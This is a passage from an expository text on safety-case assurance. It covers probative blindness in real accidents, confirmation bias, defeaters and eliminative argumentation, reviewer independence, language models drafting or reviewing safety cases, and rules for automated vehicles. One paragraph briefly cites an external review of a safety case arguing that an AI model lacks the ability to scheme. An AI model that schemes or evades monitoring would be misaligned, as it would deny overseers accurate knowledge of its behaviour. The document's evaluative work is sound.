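Safety work can fail in this way without a safety case. *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) divides such work by purpose. "Ensurance" makes a system safer, for example by adding a second way to shut it down. "Assessment" improves knowledge about safety, and "assurance" demonstrates safety to other people. An activity often serves more than one purpose. Regulators typically assume that an activity that demonstrates safety would have revealed any danger.

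When that assumption is false, Rae and Alexander call the activity probatively blind, which they define as giving people "subjective confidence in safety disproportionate to the knowledge it provides about real problems". The term applies to a particular piece of work by particular people rather than to a technique, because any technique can be blind if people use it badly.

To find examples in accident reports, they looked for activities that met four criteria:

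- Somebody actually carried out the activity.
- People intended or believed that it would provide new information about safety.
- It did not change the beliefs of those making the decisions.
- It concerned something that contributed to the accident.

The criteria exclude checks that nobody made and warnings that managers understood but failed to act on. The third criterion alone is too broad, because an honest test of a safe system may also leave beliefs almost unchanged when everybody expected it to pass. Failing an honest test, however, would have changed people's minds, and an accident report can provide only indirect evidence of that.

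The first of the four cases Rae and Alexander studied is the Boeing 787, whose batteries caused two serious incidents in January 2013. In 2006 the battery maker, GS Yuasa, drove a nail through one cell to cause a short circuit, and concluded that a short circuit would not spread to other cells. It documented only one such test, which used a development version of the battery, below its maximum operating temperature, in a set-up that did not fully match the aircraft. Thales, which designed the subsystem, relied on GS Yuasa's figures in its risk assessment. Boeing relied on Thales, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviewed Boeing's analysis without finding the problem. By then four organisations had endorsed the conclusion, but the direct evidence for it was still a single nail test.

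GS Yuasa also scanned every finished battery for defects and rejected fewer than 1%. Investigators later found that the scanner settings were too coarse to show the defects in question, so the low rejection rate was not evidence that the batteries were free of them.

The second case is the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, where a blowout killed 11 people in April 2010. The crew tested the cement seal at the bottom of the well by lowering the pressure in the drill pipe. If the pressure rose again, the seal was leaking, and it rose every time. The crew attributed this to a previously unknown "bladder effect", repeated the test on a smaller pipe, and accepted its steady reading as a pass although the pressure in the drill pipe was still high. The rig also had a blowout preventer, a device for sealing the well in an emergency. Analysts had written a 472-page risk assessment of its control system alone.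 The preventer failed because the drill pipe had buckled and was hard to cut, a possibility the assessment did not cover.

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return in 2003 after foam insulation from its fuel tank damaged its wing. Before an earlier flight, NASA staff had calculated a 1% chance that foam would come off the same area of the tank. Investigators later put the chance at about 10%. The original calculation left out several known losses and assumed that no foam had come off on flights with no record of the area.

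In the last case, an Australian government programme to insulate homes, documenting the risks seems to have led officials to overlook what people already knew. In February 2009, industry representatives warned officials that reflective foil could electrocute installers, and mentioned deaths in New Zealand. Officials and consultants then held risk workshops and produced a risk register that omitted training, competence and workplace safety. Four installers died within a year of that warning, two of them electrocuted while fixing foil with metal staples.

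### Explaining away bad results

An unwelcome test result may be due to a problem with the system or with the test. Someone who already believes strongly in the system will tend to blame the test, which is not always irrational, as Bloomfield and Rushby's testability example showed.

It is a mistake to doubt only unwelcome results. On Deepwater Horizon, the first three of four laboratory tests showed that the cement mixture was unstable. People blamed the test each time, and the well was cemented before the fourth test was complete.

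The effect on confidence is easy to calculate for the plant's shutdown system. Suppose an assessor starts with 95% confidence in a valve, and a test rig gives the wrong verdict 30% of the time, whether the valve is good or bad. The valve fails three tests and passes a fourth. If the rig's errors are independent, the four results together have a likelihood ratio of

(0.3³ × 0.7) / (0.7³ × 0.3) ≈ 0.18,

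which lowers confidence to about 78%. If the developers blame the rig for the three failures and file only the pass, the assessor who takes it at face value uses a ratio of 0.7/0.3, or 2.3, and confidence rises to almost 98%. The developers may sincerely believe that the rig was at fault. But a rig bad enough to explain three false failures also provides little reason to trust the pass.

Doubt can also disappear as people pass a finding up an organisation. During Columbia's last flight, a modelling tool predicted dangerous damage to the wing. The engineers thought the tool overestimated damage and judged the actual damage acceptable, but were not confident in that judgement. Each time somebody passed the conclusion on, they conveyed less of this uncertainty. When it reached senior managers, it confirmed what they already believed.

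### When it is likely to happen

Rae and Alexander suggest seven conditions that lead to probative blindness, each of which they illustrate from the four cases.

| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| People already believe that the system is safe | GS Yuasa had over 14,000 lithium cells in service, and none had overheated in this way |
| The aim changes from safety to compliance | On Deepwater Horizon, a standard decision tree led managers to send home a team that was waiting to check the cement by another method |
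| Success means finding no problems | During Columbia's last flight, managers worried about how the foam strike would affect the safety case for later flights |
| People want certainty and closure | Officials told the Australian minister about a "comprehensive risk assessment" but not that outside experts had left it to the department to identify the risks |
| Nobody has the skills or resources to do the work properly | The engineer who ran the damage model for Columbia had used it only twice before |
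| Safety staff work separately from designers and operators | Officials invited no electricians to the meeting about home insulation |
| It would be hard to act on a problem | FAA approval of the 787's analysis took so much work that a new problem would have been costly to raise |

Several of these also fit the Nimrod. Its safety case came decades after the design, when a serious problem would have been expensive to fix, and was meant to document a "high level of corporate confidence", a phrase Rae and Alexander quote.

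Rae and Alexander call their account of the causes "cautious hypotheses". They chose accidents in which beliefs about safety were already a prominent theme, and they had no comparison group of projects without accidents. They think the conditions they describe exist in many, perhaps most, organisations that work with safety-critical systems. If they are right, the problem is widespread, but the conditions alone cannot predict which projects will have an accident, since most of those organisations avoid one.

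To test their ideas, they propose studying safety work in normal operation, where researchers can vary the techniques and conditions. They would ask how often safety activities lead to significant changes in design or operation, and whether the technique, the people or the setting explains those changes. The assessor of the shutdown system could ask the developers a similar question. If four years of hazard analysis, reviews and testing have not changed any valve, limit or line of code, either the first design was remarkably good or the work could not find faults. The assessor should then examine the methods before giving the results much weight. The number of changes would be a poor target, though, because developers could easily raise it by making trivial ones.

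### Whether safety cases make the problem worse

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has criticised safety cases as a method. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she uses the term narrowly, to mean an argument about why a system is safe. Hawkins summarises two of the main objections. The first is that authors who presume a system is safe look for supporting evidence and tend to ignore the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. The second is that the assurance comes after the design is settled.

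Leveson prefers rules that specify what a developer must do. In *The Next Accident Awaits*, a discussion on a safety engineering mailing list, Leveson (2014) argued that a required process is not subject to confirmation bias because the developer follows it and does not choose what to show the regulator. In a later exchange on the list, Rae summarised another of Leveson's arguments, that a regulator who reads a one-sided argument may adopt the developer's way of thinking instead of opposing it. Ladkin asked in reply why, if the bias is such a problem, it doesn't badly affect the engineers who check designs for American civil aircraft certification.

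The Boeing 787's battery was certified by showing that it complied with set requirements, and both Boeing's authorised representatives and FAA engineers missed a weak assumption. Rae and Alexander count 58 uses of the word "compliance" in the accident report and 18 of "risk". This suggests that a fixed process can limit what developers leave out, but cannot ensure that anybody looks for problems outside its requirements.

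Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop Britain's offshore safety case regime, replied to Leveson's 2011 paper in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He accepts that confirmation bias is a danger and says this is why the British and Australian offshore regimes depend on a well-qualified regulator who challenges each case. He rejects Leveson's statement that industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates, because she gives no source for it. But the British statistics he cites begin in the late 1990s, several years after the offshore regime started, so they cannot show whether the regime reduced accidents.

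The best evidence Wilkinson offers is a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra. It found good support for the view that the offshore regulations had improved how companies identify and control hazards. For some companies, preparing the safety case was the first time they had examined their operations in such a structured way. However, the review was about perceived benefits, and some companies doubted that these justified the cost. The review also doesn't support the practice Haddon-Cave condemned, because a company learns little about its own operations if a consultant writes the case and nobody reads it.

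Much of the criticism of safety cases relies on the Nimrod accident. Leveson discusses it at length, which Wilkinson considers unbalanced. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* also cites it when describing a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe. Papers that cite the same accident are not independent evidence against safety cases. The accident shows that a worthless safety case can win approval, but not how often this happens.

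Habli and colleagues consider confirmation bias in safety cases a credible concern, and warn that without better evidence their field risks a "crisis of legitimacy". They dismiss the objection that developers produce safety cases only at the end of a project, on the grounds that good practice is to begin early. But Rae and Alexander describe retrospective safety cases as common practice, which suggests that the objection still applies to many real projects.

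Habli and colleagues also argue that safety cases are very likely to have some effect. At the least, they use money that could have paid for other safety work, and the engineers who produce them come to think they are valuable. The engineers may be right, but they would think this even if the cases did no good, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence that the method works. Habli and colleagues propose that researchers write down several rival accounts of how a safety case affects an engineering project, including some unfavourable ones, and observe real projects to see which account fits best.

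### Experiments on information and confidence

People can become more confident as they read more without becoming more accurate, even when they have no stake in the answer. The best-known demonstration is Stuart Oskamp's *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965). Oskamp gave 32 people, including eight clinical psychologists and a larger number of psychology students, the life history of a real young man in four instalments. After each instalment, they answered the same 25 five-choice questions about his behaviour and attitudes and estimated their chance of being right. Guessing would have scored 20%.

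| Instalments read | Correct answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 33% |
| 2 | 23% | 39% |
| 3 | 28% | 46% |
| 4 | 28% | 53% |

After three more instalments, the participants' accuracy had risen by about 2 percentage points and their confidence by about 20. They also changed fewer answers with each instalment, so the later material mostly made them surer of opinions they already held.

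Claire Tsai, Joshua Klayman and Reid Hastie found a related effect in *Effects of Amount of Information on Judgment Accuracy and Confidence* (2008). They asked people who knew a lot about American college football to predict the results of games, and gave them statistics in batches. Across three studies, people's confidence rose more than their accuracy as they received more information. The researchers suggest that people don't allow for their limited ability to use extra information.

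Neither experiment involved engineers or safety documents, and assessors differ from the participants in ways that could make the effect weaker or stronger. An assessor can ask for a missing test, consult a colleague and spend weeks on a question. Some safety evidence is also far more informative than anything in Oskamp's instalments, and a reader is right to become more confident after 4,602 sound tests. On the other hand, developers choose what goes into a safety case, whereas Oskamp did not choose the material to support a particular answer. Assessors also rarely get the feedback that football fans get after every game.

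In *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, Rae and Alexander (2017) observe that using experts, gathering several opinions and combining those opinions with formal techniques all increase confidence in a safety analysis. These practices may not make the analysis more accurate. For example, five assessors may agree because they all read the same misleading file.

An assessor could guard against the effect by writing down their confidence as a number before reading each new report, and listing the results that would raise or lower it. If their confidence rises after they read a 300-page appendix, they should be able to name the result that raised it.

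### Safety cases drafted by language models

A well-written safety case used to be weak evidence that a team had put in effort and understood its own system, because a coherent argument was hard to write otherwise. Language models can now produce fluent technical documents in minutes, so good writing is even weaker evidence of either.

Suppose that before language models, 90% of teams with an adequate shutdown system could write a coherent safety case, as could 45% of teams with an inadequate one. A coherent case would then have a likelihood ratio of 2, enough to raise an assessor's confidence that the system is adequate from 95% to 97.4%. If language models increase those proportions to 95% and 90%, the ratio falls to about 1.06, and a coherent case should raise confidence only to 95.3%. These percentages are invented, but the ratio is likely to fall whatever the real ones are, because writing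 help makes the most difference to teams that could not have written a coherent case without it. An assessor whose confidence still rises to 97.4% will be overconfident.

A model can also repeat the errors of the Nimrod safety case more efficiently. If engineers give it the design documents but not the maintenance records, it will describe the aircraft as designed, with insulation on every duct. It may also copy the pattern of earlier safety cases. The Military Aviation Authority, drawing on an article by Tim Kelly of the University of York, warns that organisations should worry when all the safety cases in a field start to look alike, because their writers may be fitting the system to a familiar structure instead of thinking about it.

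Habli and colleagues suggest that the manual work of writing a safety case, which researchers often treat as a weakness, may be part of why safety cases work, because it makes engineers understand their system better. That benefit might be lost if software did the work. Habli and colleagues were writing about automation in general, before language models were widely used for this, and they proposed observing engineers to find out. If they are right, two identical safety cases could justify different levels of confidence, because engineers who wrote the argument that the hazard list is complete had to check the list for gaps, while engineers who asked a model to write it may not have.

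## How a safety case is challenged and reviewed

The developers of a shutdown system look for evidence that it works, while a challenger asks how that claim could be false and looks for evidence that would rule out each possibility. Both may read the same reports, but the challenger has a reason to examine the test oracle and the specification before anyone runs many more tests.

### Eliminative argumentation

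Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, turned this approach into a method now known as eliminative argumentation. It follows Francis Bacon's principle that confidence in a claim grows as people identify specific reasons for doubting it and remove them. The three researchers call these reasons defeaters and treat a test that eliminates none of them as irrelevant to the claim, even if the result is favourable.

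They distinguish three kinds of defeater, and illustrate them with Toulmin's argument that Harry is a British citizen because he was born in Bermuda. A *rebutting* defeater attacks the claim (Harry has renounced his citizenship). An *undermining* defeater attacks the evidence (Harry was born in London). An *undercutting* defeater attacks the inference (both of his parents were foreigners who had not settled in Bermuda, so birth there did not make him British). If either of the last two is true, Harry may still be British, but the argument no longer gives a reason to think so.

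Each kind has a counterpart in the testing leg of the shutdown case.

| Kind | Example | Evidence that would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The program ignores a blocked outlet, which causes a third of all emergencies | Enough passed tests with a blocked outlet, or a proof that covers that case |
| Undermining | The oracle passes valves that take four seconds to close | Trials in which testers deliberately slow the valves and the oracle reports every failure |
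| Undercutting | Pressure rises faster in the real vessel than in the simulator | Plant records showing that the simulated rises match real ones |

More passes from the same simulator and oracle would help only with the first.

Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, applies the method to almost the same claim, a pfd below 0.001 with 99% statistical certainty, but the evidence is a static analysis that found no coding errors. Four defeaters undermine that evidence. The tool may be unable to detect some errors, the engineers may have used it wrongly, they may have dismissed a real error as a false alarm, or they may not have analysed all the code. Even if the developers remove all four, the inference still fails because of a defeater that better static analysis cannot remove. Static analysis cannot find timing errors or mistakes in the requirements, which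 could push the pfd above the limit.

Sometimes the search turns up counterevidence, such as a valve that sticks in cold weather. According to Goodenough, the developers can then fix the valve, restrict the claim to warm conditions, show that the report was mistaken, or accept the finding and the lower confidence that results. The argument doesn't need to change if it already lists sticking valves as an open doubt.

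BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes how the software company added this method to its GSN diagrams. The engineer who prepares the case is asked to argue that the system is unsafe, so that confirmation bias helps them find faults. The approach is sensible, but the company's description of its own practice doesn't show how well it works.

### What a count of removed doubts means

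Goodenough and colleagues express confidence as *i*/*n*, where *n* is the number of defeaters engineers have identified and *i* is the number they have eliminated, a measure from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. In their example, a program has four blocks of code, and the claim is that none contains an error that would make every run that reaches it fail. One successful test runs through three of the blocks, so it eliminates three of the four rebutting defeaters, and confidence is 3/4.

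They say the measure records how much of the known doubt the engineers have dealt with, and has little to do with the probability that the claim is true. A score of 3/4 does not mean 75%. Nor does 2/4 equal 1/2, because 2/4 leaves two doubts and 1/2 leaves only one.

The count also gives every doubt equal weight. In the earlier example, four percentage points of the assessor's 5% doubt concerned the oracle and one concerned faults that more tests could reveal, yet removing either doubt raises the count from 0/2 to 1/2.

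The count also depends on how the author divides the doubts. Suppose there are two, a coding error and a wrong specification, and the developers have removed only the first, for a score of 1/2. If they list coding errors separately for each of nine modules, the same work scores 9/10. Averages over hazards have the same flaw. A developer who thinks of one doubt and removes it scores 1/1, which Goodenough and colleagues call total confidence, while a more diligent developer who finds 40 and removes 38 scores only 38/40. The list of doubts is useful to an assessor, but I/n is a poor basis for comparing two safety cases.

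A more serious weakness is that reviewers can't list doubts that nobody has thought of. Goodenough and colleagues accept this and compare it with hazard analysis, which never finds every hazard either. Checklists help a little. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) sorts defeaters from six safety arguments into seven broad categories, which could prompt a reviewer to look somewhere new, though a list drawn from past doubts is best at finding similar ones.

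Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, suggests estimating the number of missing defeaters the way ecologists estimate the fish in a lake, by tagging one catch and seeing how many tagged fish turn up in the next. If two reviewers find *n*₁ and *n*₂ defeaters, and *m* appear on both lists, the estimated total is

*n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

Suppose one reviewer of the shutdown case lists 20 defeaters, another lists 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's defeaters, so the second list presumably contains about half of all the defeaters, for a total of about 30. Together the reviewers found 25, so about five are missing. This estimate assumes that the reviewers search independently and that every defeater is equally easy to find. Reviewers with the same training will find too many of the same defeaters, which makes the estimate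 too low. Bloomfield calls the idea speculative, and the estimate can't include doubts that neither reviewer could have imagined.

### Indefeasible cases and residual doubts

The search for objections could go on forever, so developers need a rule for stopping. Bloomfield and Rushby require the justification for a decision to be *indefeasible*, which means that people have considered and countered all reasonable objections thoroughly enough to be confident that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. A doubt does not count against the case if it would change some of the text but not the decision.

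The definition is demanding, but "credible" leaves room for judgement. Engineers who have never seen a pressure sensor freeze may not find that failure credible. Calling a case indefeasible therefore means that its reviewers could think of no credible doubt that would defeat it, so it matters who reviewed it.

Some defeaters will remain unresolved. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a system designed to tolerate two faults, with good evidence that this is enough for any expected mission, though a third fault could still occur. For each remaining doubt, they want the developers to estimate the risk by multiplying the problem's likelihood by the severity of its consequences. If the risk is unacceptable, the developers go back and review the design or the argument, but other risks may be acceptable or unavoidable. Either way, somebody must make the decision consciously and record it in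 the safety case.

Suppose the shutdown system works with one faulty pressure sensor but not two, and two are faulty in 1 emergency out of 50,000. This adds 0.00002 to the pfd, or 2% of the permitted 0.001, and an assessor could reasonably accept it. Sixty such doubts, each accepted separately, would add 0.0012 and exceed the limit on their own, so someone has to keep a running total. A risk labelled "unavoidable" can still be too large, in which case the plant should not run.

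*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record for each defeater, including its severity, the reviewer, the mitigation and the remaining risk. An engineer who later wants to remove a sensor can then check which accepted doubt depended on it. Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend that evaluators finish with a "sentencing statement" that sets out how they understand the system, what they think of the case and what they decided about deployment.

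### Finding the assumption that matters most

An assessor with forty open questions and time for only five can use sensitivity analysis to find the ones that could most reduce confidence in the top claim. This involves changing one judgement at a time and recalculating that confidence.

Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, give a small example with two items of evidence for an algorithm. The assessor is 90% confident that the test results are right, but thinks they would give only 17% support to the claim. The formal proof would settle the matter if correct, but nobody has checked it, so confidence in it is 50%. If either item can support the claim independently, confidence is

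1 − (1 − 0.9 × 0.17) × (1 − 0.5 × 1) ≈ 58%.

Making the test results certain would raise total confidence to only about 59%. If an expert check raised confidence in the proof to 90%, the total would rise to about 92%.

Ordinary sensitivity analysis follows the branches of the argument, so it misses anything that affects several branches at once. Hobbs and colleagues began their work after a safety case had been issued and engineers then discovered that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration. The fault cast doubt on every test that had used the equipment, but the diagram of the argument could not show which tests had. They propose attaching extra facts to each item of evidence, such as who produced it, what equipment they used, and who approved it and when.

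They tried this on a safety case for a train control system, with 58 claims and 42 items of evidence. Their program detected that an approver, Jane Green, had approved a 29-page verification report less than three hours after its submission. It then searched for her other approvals and found that she had approved almost all of the verification reports. Doubting those reports cut confidence in the top claim by 67.68%. The decimals mean little, since Hobbs and colleagues treat the starting figures as rough. Three hours may also be enough for a good reviewer who knows the system. But a loss of about two-thirds is a good reason to ask a second person to read some of the reports.

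The shutdown case has the same kind of hidden link, because both legs rely on the same specification. If the oracle turns out to be broken, the assessor still has the proof, and if the proof tool turns out to be faulty, the tests remain. But a wrong specification can leave the assessor with neither, so it is the first thing to check unless there is already very strong evidence that it is right.

### What practitioners do

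Most people who work on safety cases do none of these calculations. In a study published in 2024, researchers interviewed 19 practitioners who had contributed to real assurance cases and analysed the transcripts for common themes. The practitioners usually gained confidence through peer review, a search for defeaters, and comparison with a checklist. They preferred qualitative methods and were wary of numerical ones. They said the obstacles to formal methods of assessing confidence included the extra work, the lack of guidance, results that were subjective and hard to interpret, and doubt about whether the methods could be trusted. That doubt is reasonable, given how many published methods Graydon and Holloway found flaws in. Nineteen interviews are too few to show how common each practice is, but they suggest that confidence in most safety cases depends on how well people review them.

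Under the usual guidance for GSN, which *LLMs as Judges* (2025) summarises, a reviewer first works out what the argument is. The reviewer then checks its form (for example, that no premise depends on the conclusion), checks that it is complete and clear enough to judge, and looks for defeaters. This can take a lot of reading, since the safety case for an air traffic control system may run to more than 500 pages and cite nearly 400 other documents.

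Mayo, Weaver and Kelly (2006), in *Gaining Confidence in Goal-based Safety Cases*, add that an assessor's confidence depends on the novelty of the argument, the experience of the people involved and the scale of the system, and that these influences often go unstated. Some of them are legitimate evidence, but nobody can challenge them unless the assessor writes them down.

### Whether reviewers find the flaws

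There is little controlled evidence on how well reviewers assess safety cases. No one appears to have published the obvious experiment, which is to plant known flaws in a safety case, give it to experienced reviewers, and count how many flaws they find and how many sound steps they wrongly reject.

Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* discusses a study in which Greenwell and colleagues found 45 fallacies in three real safety arguments. In 16 cases the argument gave the wrong reasons for a claim, and in ten the language was ambiguous. Each of the two reviewers missed some fallacies that the other found. Some disagreement is natural, because one bad step can fit the definitions of several fallacies, but the result suggests that a single reviewer is not enough.

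Software that checks logic would have been little help, since none of the seven types of fallacy was strictly formal. Graydon illustrates this with a program given the premises that banks are next to rivers and that the Desert Bank is a bank. The program validly concludes that the Desert Bank is next to a river, because it can't detect that "bank" has two meanings. Graydon proposes experiments to measure how many formal errors human reviewers miss, how long they take, and how much they agree about whether evidence is sufficient.

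How much an approval should raise confidence depends heavily on the missing detection rate. Suppose every inadequate shutdown case contains one serious flaw, and a reviewer always approves an adequate case. If the reviewer catches 90% of the flaws, approval has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises an assessor's confidence from 95% to 99.5%. If the reviewer catches only 30%, the ratio is about 1.4 and confidence rises to 96.4%. Today an assessor has to guess which rate is closer to the truth. A company could get some evidence of its own reviewers' detection rate by planting a few flaws in a draft, as long as it keeps a list of them and removes them after the review.

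### Language models as reviewers

Language models may appeal to reviewers as a source of extra objections, or defeaters, because they work quickly and their output is not limited by concern about offending the developers. Most tests compare this output with defeaters that people have already found. *CoDefeater* (2024) used 103 known defeaters from a case for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams, and 20 from a case for small drones. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025) describes a test on 58 propositions about the collider, in which human raters judged that a model had completely identified more than half of the defeaters.

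That figure is the share of items on someone else's list that the models found, and Graydon and Lehman doubt that it shows much. The examples were published before the models' training ended, so a model might have been repeating what it had read. Most were also small academic cases that left out much of what a real one needs. Graydon and Lehman found no evidence in the 14 works they reviewed that the models' ability extends to full safety arguments.

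This kind of test cannot supply a false-alarm rate either. When a model proposes a defeater that is not on the human list, it may be nonsense or it may be a doubt that everybody missed, and only an expert who examines it can tell. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) addresses this problem using 171 defeaters that a model generated for the collider and for a car's adaptive cruise control. Human reviewers examined what each doubt was, where in the argument it applied and why it mattered. Automating the work is attractive because, at an hour per defeater, one person would need more than four weeks of full-time work.

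Bloomfield used ChatGPT and Gemini to look for defeaters in the report of a project called Hardens. Both models raised the same core risks, such as unsound tools and incomplete requirements, and each found problems the other missed. Using the fish-tagging formula, Bloomfield estimated a total of about 70 defeaters from lists of about 40. The true total could be higher, because the models share much of their training data and their lists are therefore not independent samples. Neither model named the defeater that Bloomfield considered most important, although both found the general class it belonged to. Bloomfield found the dialogue helpful for understanding the system but "somewhat addictive", and warned that a large number of plausible objections can take attention away from the few that matter.

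*LLMs as Judges* compared four models as reviewers of whole assurance cases. DeepSeek-R1 did best, but people still had to refine its reviews. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are much stronger, so the old hit rates probably understate what models can find now. But stronger models do not solve the problem of scoring, and they may make supervision harder, because a persuasive false alarm takes longer to dismiss. Graydon and Lehman point out that supervising a model's output is a different task from reviewing an argument, and that nobody knows how well people do it. They suggest comparing models with an inexpensive alternative, a person with a good checklist.

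### What makes a reviewer independent

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends both internal and external challengers whose explicit goal is to find flaws, on the grounds that developers have blind spots about their own systems. Internal challengers know where to look for flaws, while external challengers have less to lose by finding them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an external review of a Google DeepMind safety case in which two reviewers each examined a separate branch of the argument and then criticised each other's work. They found missing warrants, unresolved defeaters and an incomplete top claim.

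Employing a reviewer from another organisation does not guarantee a proper review. The Nimrod's adviser came from another organisation and still approved reports it had not read. To judge what a reviewer's approval is worth, an assessor should ask what access the reviewer had, how the reviewer was paid and whether the reviewer could refuse approval.

Access means seeing the raw evidence and choosing which parts to see. A summary of the shutdown tests would show 4,602 passes whether or not the oracle was working. If 3% of the recorded passes were really failures, a reviewer who checked 100 randomly chosen recordings of the valves would have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, but might find none if the developers had picked the recordings. The evaluation group METR, which reviewed a risk report by the AI company Anthropic in 2026, thought less of the company's monitoring after seeing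 examples that the public version left out.

Pay matters because the developer often chooses the reviewer and may choose another one next time. Suppose the reviewer who catches 90% of serious flaws approves half of the cases in which they find one, for fear of losing the client. Inadequate cases then win approval 55% of the time instead of 10%. The likelihood ratio of an approval drops from 10 to 1.8, so an approval should raise the assessor's confidence from 95% to only 97.2%, although the reviewer is as skilled as before. Paying a fixed fee in advance, or having the regulator appoint the reviewer, would weaken the incentive. It also seems that nobody has measured the extent to which money distorts safety case reviews.

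Finally, a reviewer must be able to reject a safety case, and to say "I can't tell" without that counting as approval. The British offshore regulator gained this power after the Piper Alpha disaster. A consultant whose objections go only to the project manager lacks it, because the manager can overrule the objections and there will still be an accurate record that an independent expert reviewed the case. An assessor can ask to see the reviewer's original comments as well as the final report, and ask how often the reviewer has rejected a case and what happened afterwards.

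## Safety cases for automated vehicles

The developers of the plant's shutdown system can list most of the emergencies in which it must act. A self-driving car has to deal with cyclists, floods, roadworks and police officers waving it on, and nobody can write a complete list of such situations. It is therefore hard to devise a test that separates all safe cars from dangerous ones. Under the newest rules, regulators instead ask the manufacturer for a safety case.

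### What the rules require

In June 2026, governments at a United Nations forum on vehicle regulation agreed on two sets of rules for automated driving systems. These systems do all the driving while switched on, within conditions the manufacturer specifies, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. The two sets have much the same technical content but different legal force.

Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template, and each country decides whether to adopt all or part of it, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) by NHTSA, the American vehicle safety regulator. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), which reproduces the forum's records, lists twelve parties that voted for the regulation on 24 June, including the EU, China and the United States.

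UN Regulation No. 185 binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. The United Nations (2026) still called it a draft in a notice to governments dated 30 July, so headlines such as CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* were premature for this regulation. It will take effect at the end of January 2027, six months after the notice, unless more than a fifth of the countries object.

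Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that both texts require the manufacturer to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer also needs a safety management system, which is a set of procedures for handling risk from design to retirement. UN News (2026) reports that auditors must check these procedures, and that simulators and other test environments must meet strict credibility criteria.

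The rules contain few numbers. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes a typical requirement from the draft: "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". No finite set of tests can establish that, so much depends on the safety argument and on whoever reviews it. The comparison with a human driver is also partly up to the manufacturer. A July proposal for the official guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the idea of a competent and careful driver. A reviewer should treat that explanation as a claim that needs evidence.

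The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already sets binding EU rules for fully automated vehicles that operate in a predefined area, follow a fixed route, or park themselves in a car park. The manufacturer must supply documents demonstrating that the system is free of "unreasonable risk", defined as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This standard is easier to meet than the UN's, because ordinary drivers include tired and drunk ones.

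Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a vehicle to be able to drive itself "safely and legally". The draft Statement of Safety Principles will guide the Transport Secretary in applying that test, according to the UK government's *Automated Vehicles*. The draft has ten principles and aims for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, as CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* explains. The consultation on the draft closed on 9 September 2026. The government expects to complete the whole framework by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026).

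China plans to introduce a national standard in July 2027. In January 2026 its delegate told a UN working party that the corresponding national regulation built on the draft global text and added more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026), so China will probably require a safety case.

| Rules | Safety case | Who examines it | After deployment | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 (draft) | Required | The authority that grants approval | The manufacturer monitors its vehicles and reports significant safety events | Inside Global Tech |
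| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Required | An assessor, depending on the country | The same | Inside Global Tech |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Documents that serve the same purpose | The approval authority or its technical service | The manufacturer reports data on safety in use | European Commission |
| Britain's draft principles | Depends on an authorisation process still to come | The Transport Secretary applies the self-driving test | Yearly evaluation of each fleet's performance | UK government; Beyond the Vote |

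The United States has no federal rule of this kind. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, last issued in 2017, and may add a chapter on safety cases.

Under UN Regulation No. 185, countries recognise each other's approvals, so a single review could admit a car to dozens of countries. This makes the quality of each review especially important. Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the competencies of approval authorities would also apply to countries that receive an approval granted elsewhere. Britain's delegate replied that it would apply only to the authorities that grant approvals.

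UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, describes what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should contain. It lists topics that the argument must address and calls for an independent assessment, but it sets no pass mark for driving and prescribes no technology. The company making the safety case chooses safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds on the road. For the claim that cars obey road closures, an indicator could be the number of closures they enter per million miles.

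### What each kind of evidence supports

*Component safety analysis* examines what happens when a part fails, for example whether the car can still stop if a brake controller fails. It supports claims about what the EU regulation calls functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions. The regulation uses a separate term, operational safety, for hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a missed detection, fog or foreseeable misuse. Even a perfect component analysis does not show whether a working camera and computer will recognise a pedestrian against low sunlight.

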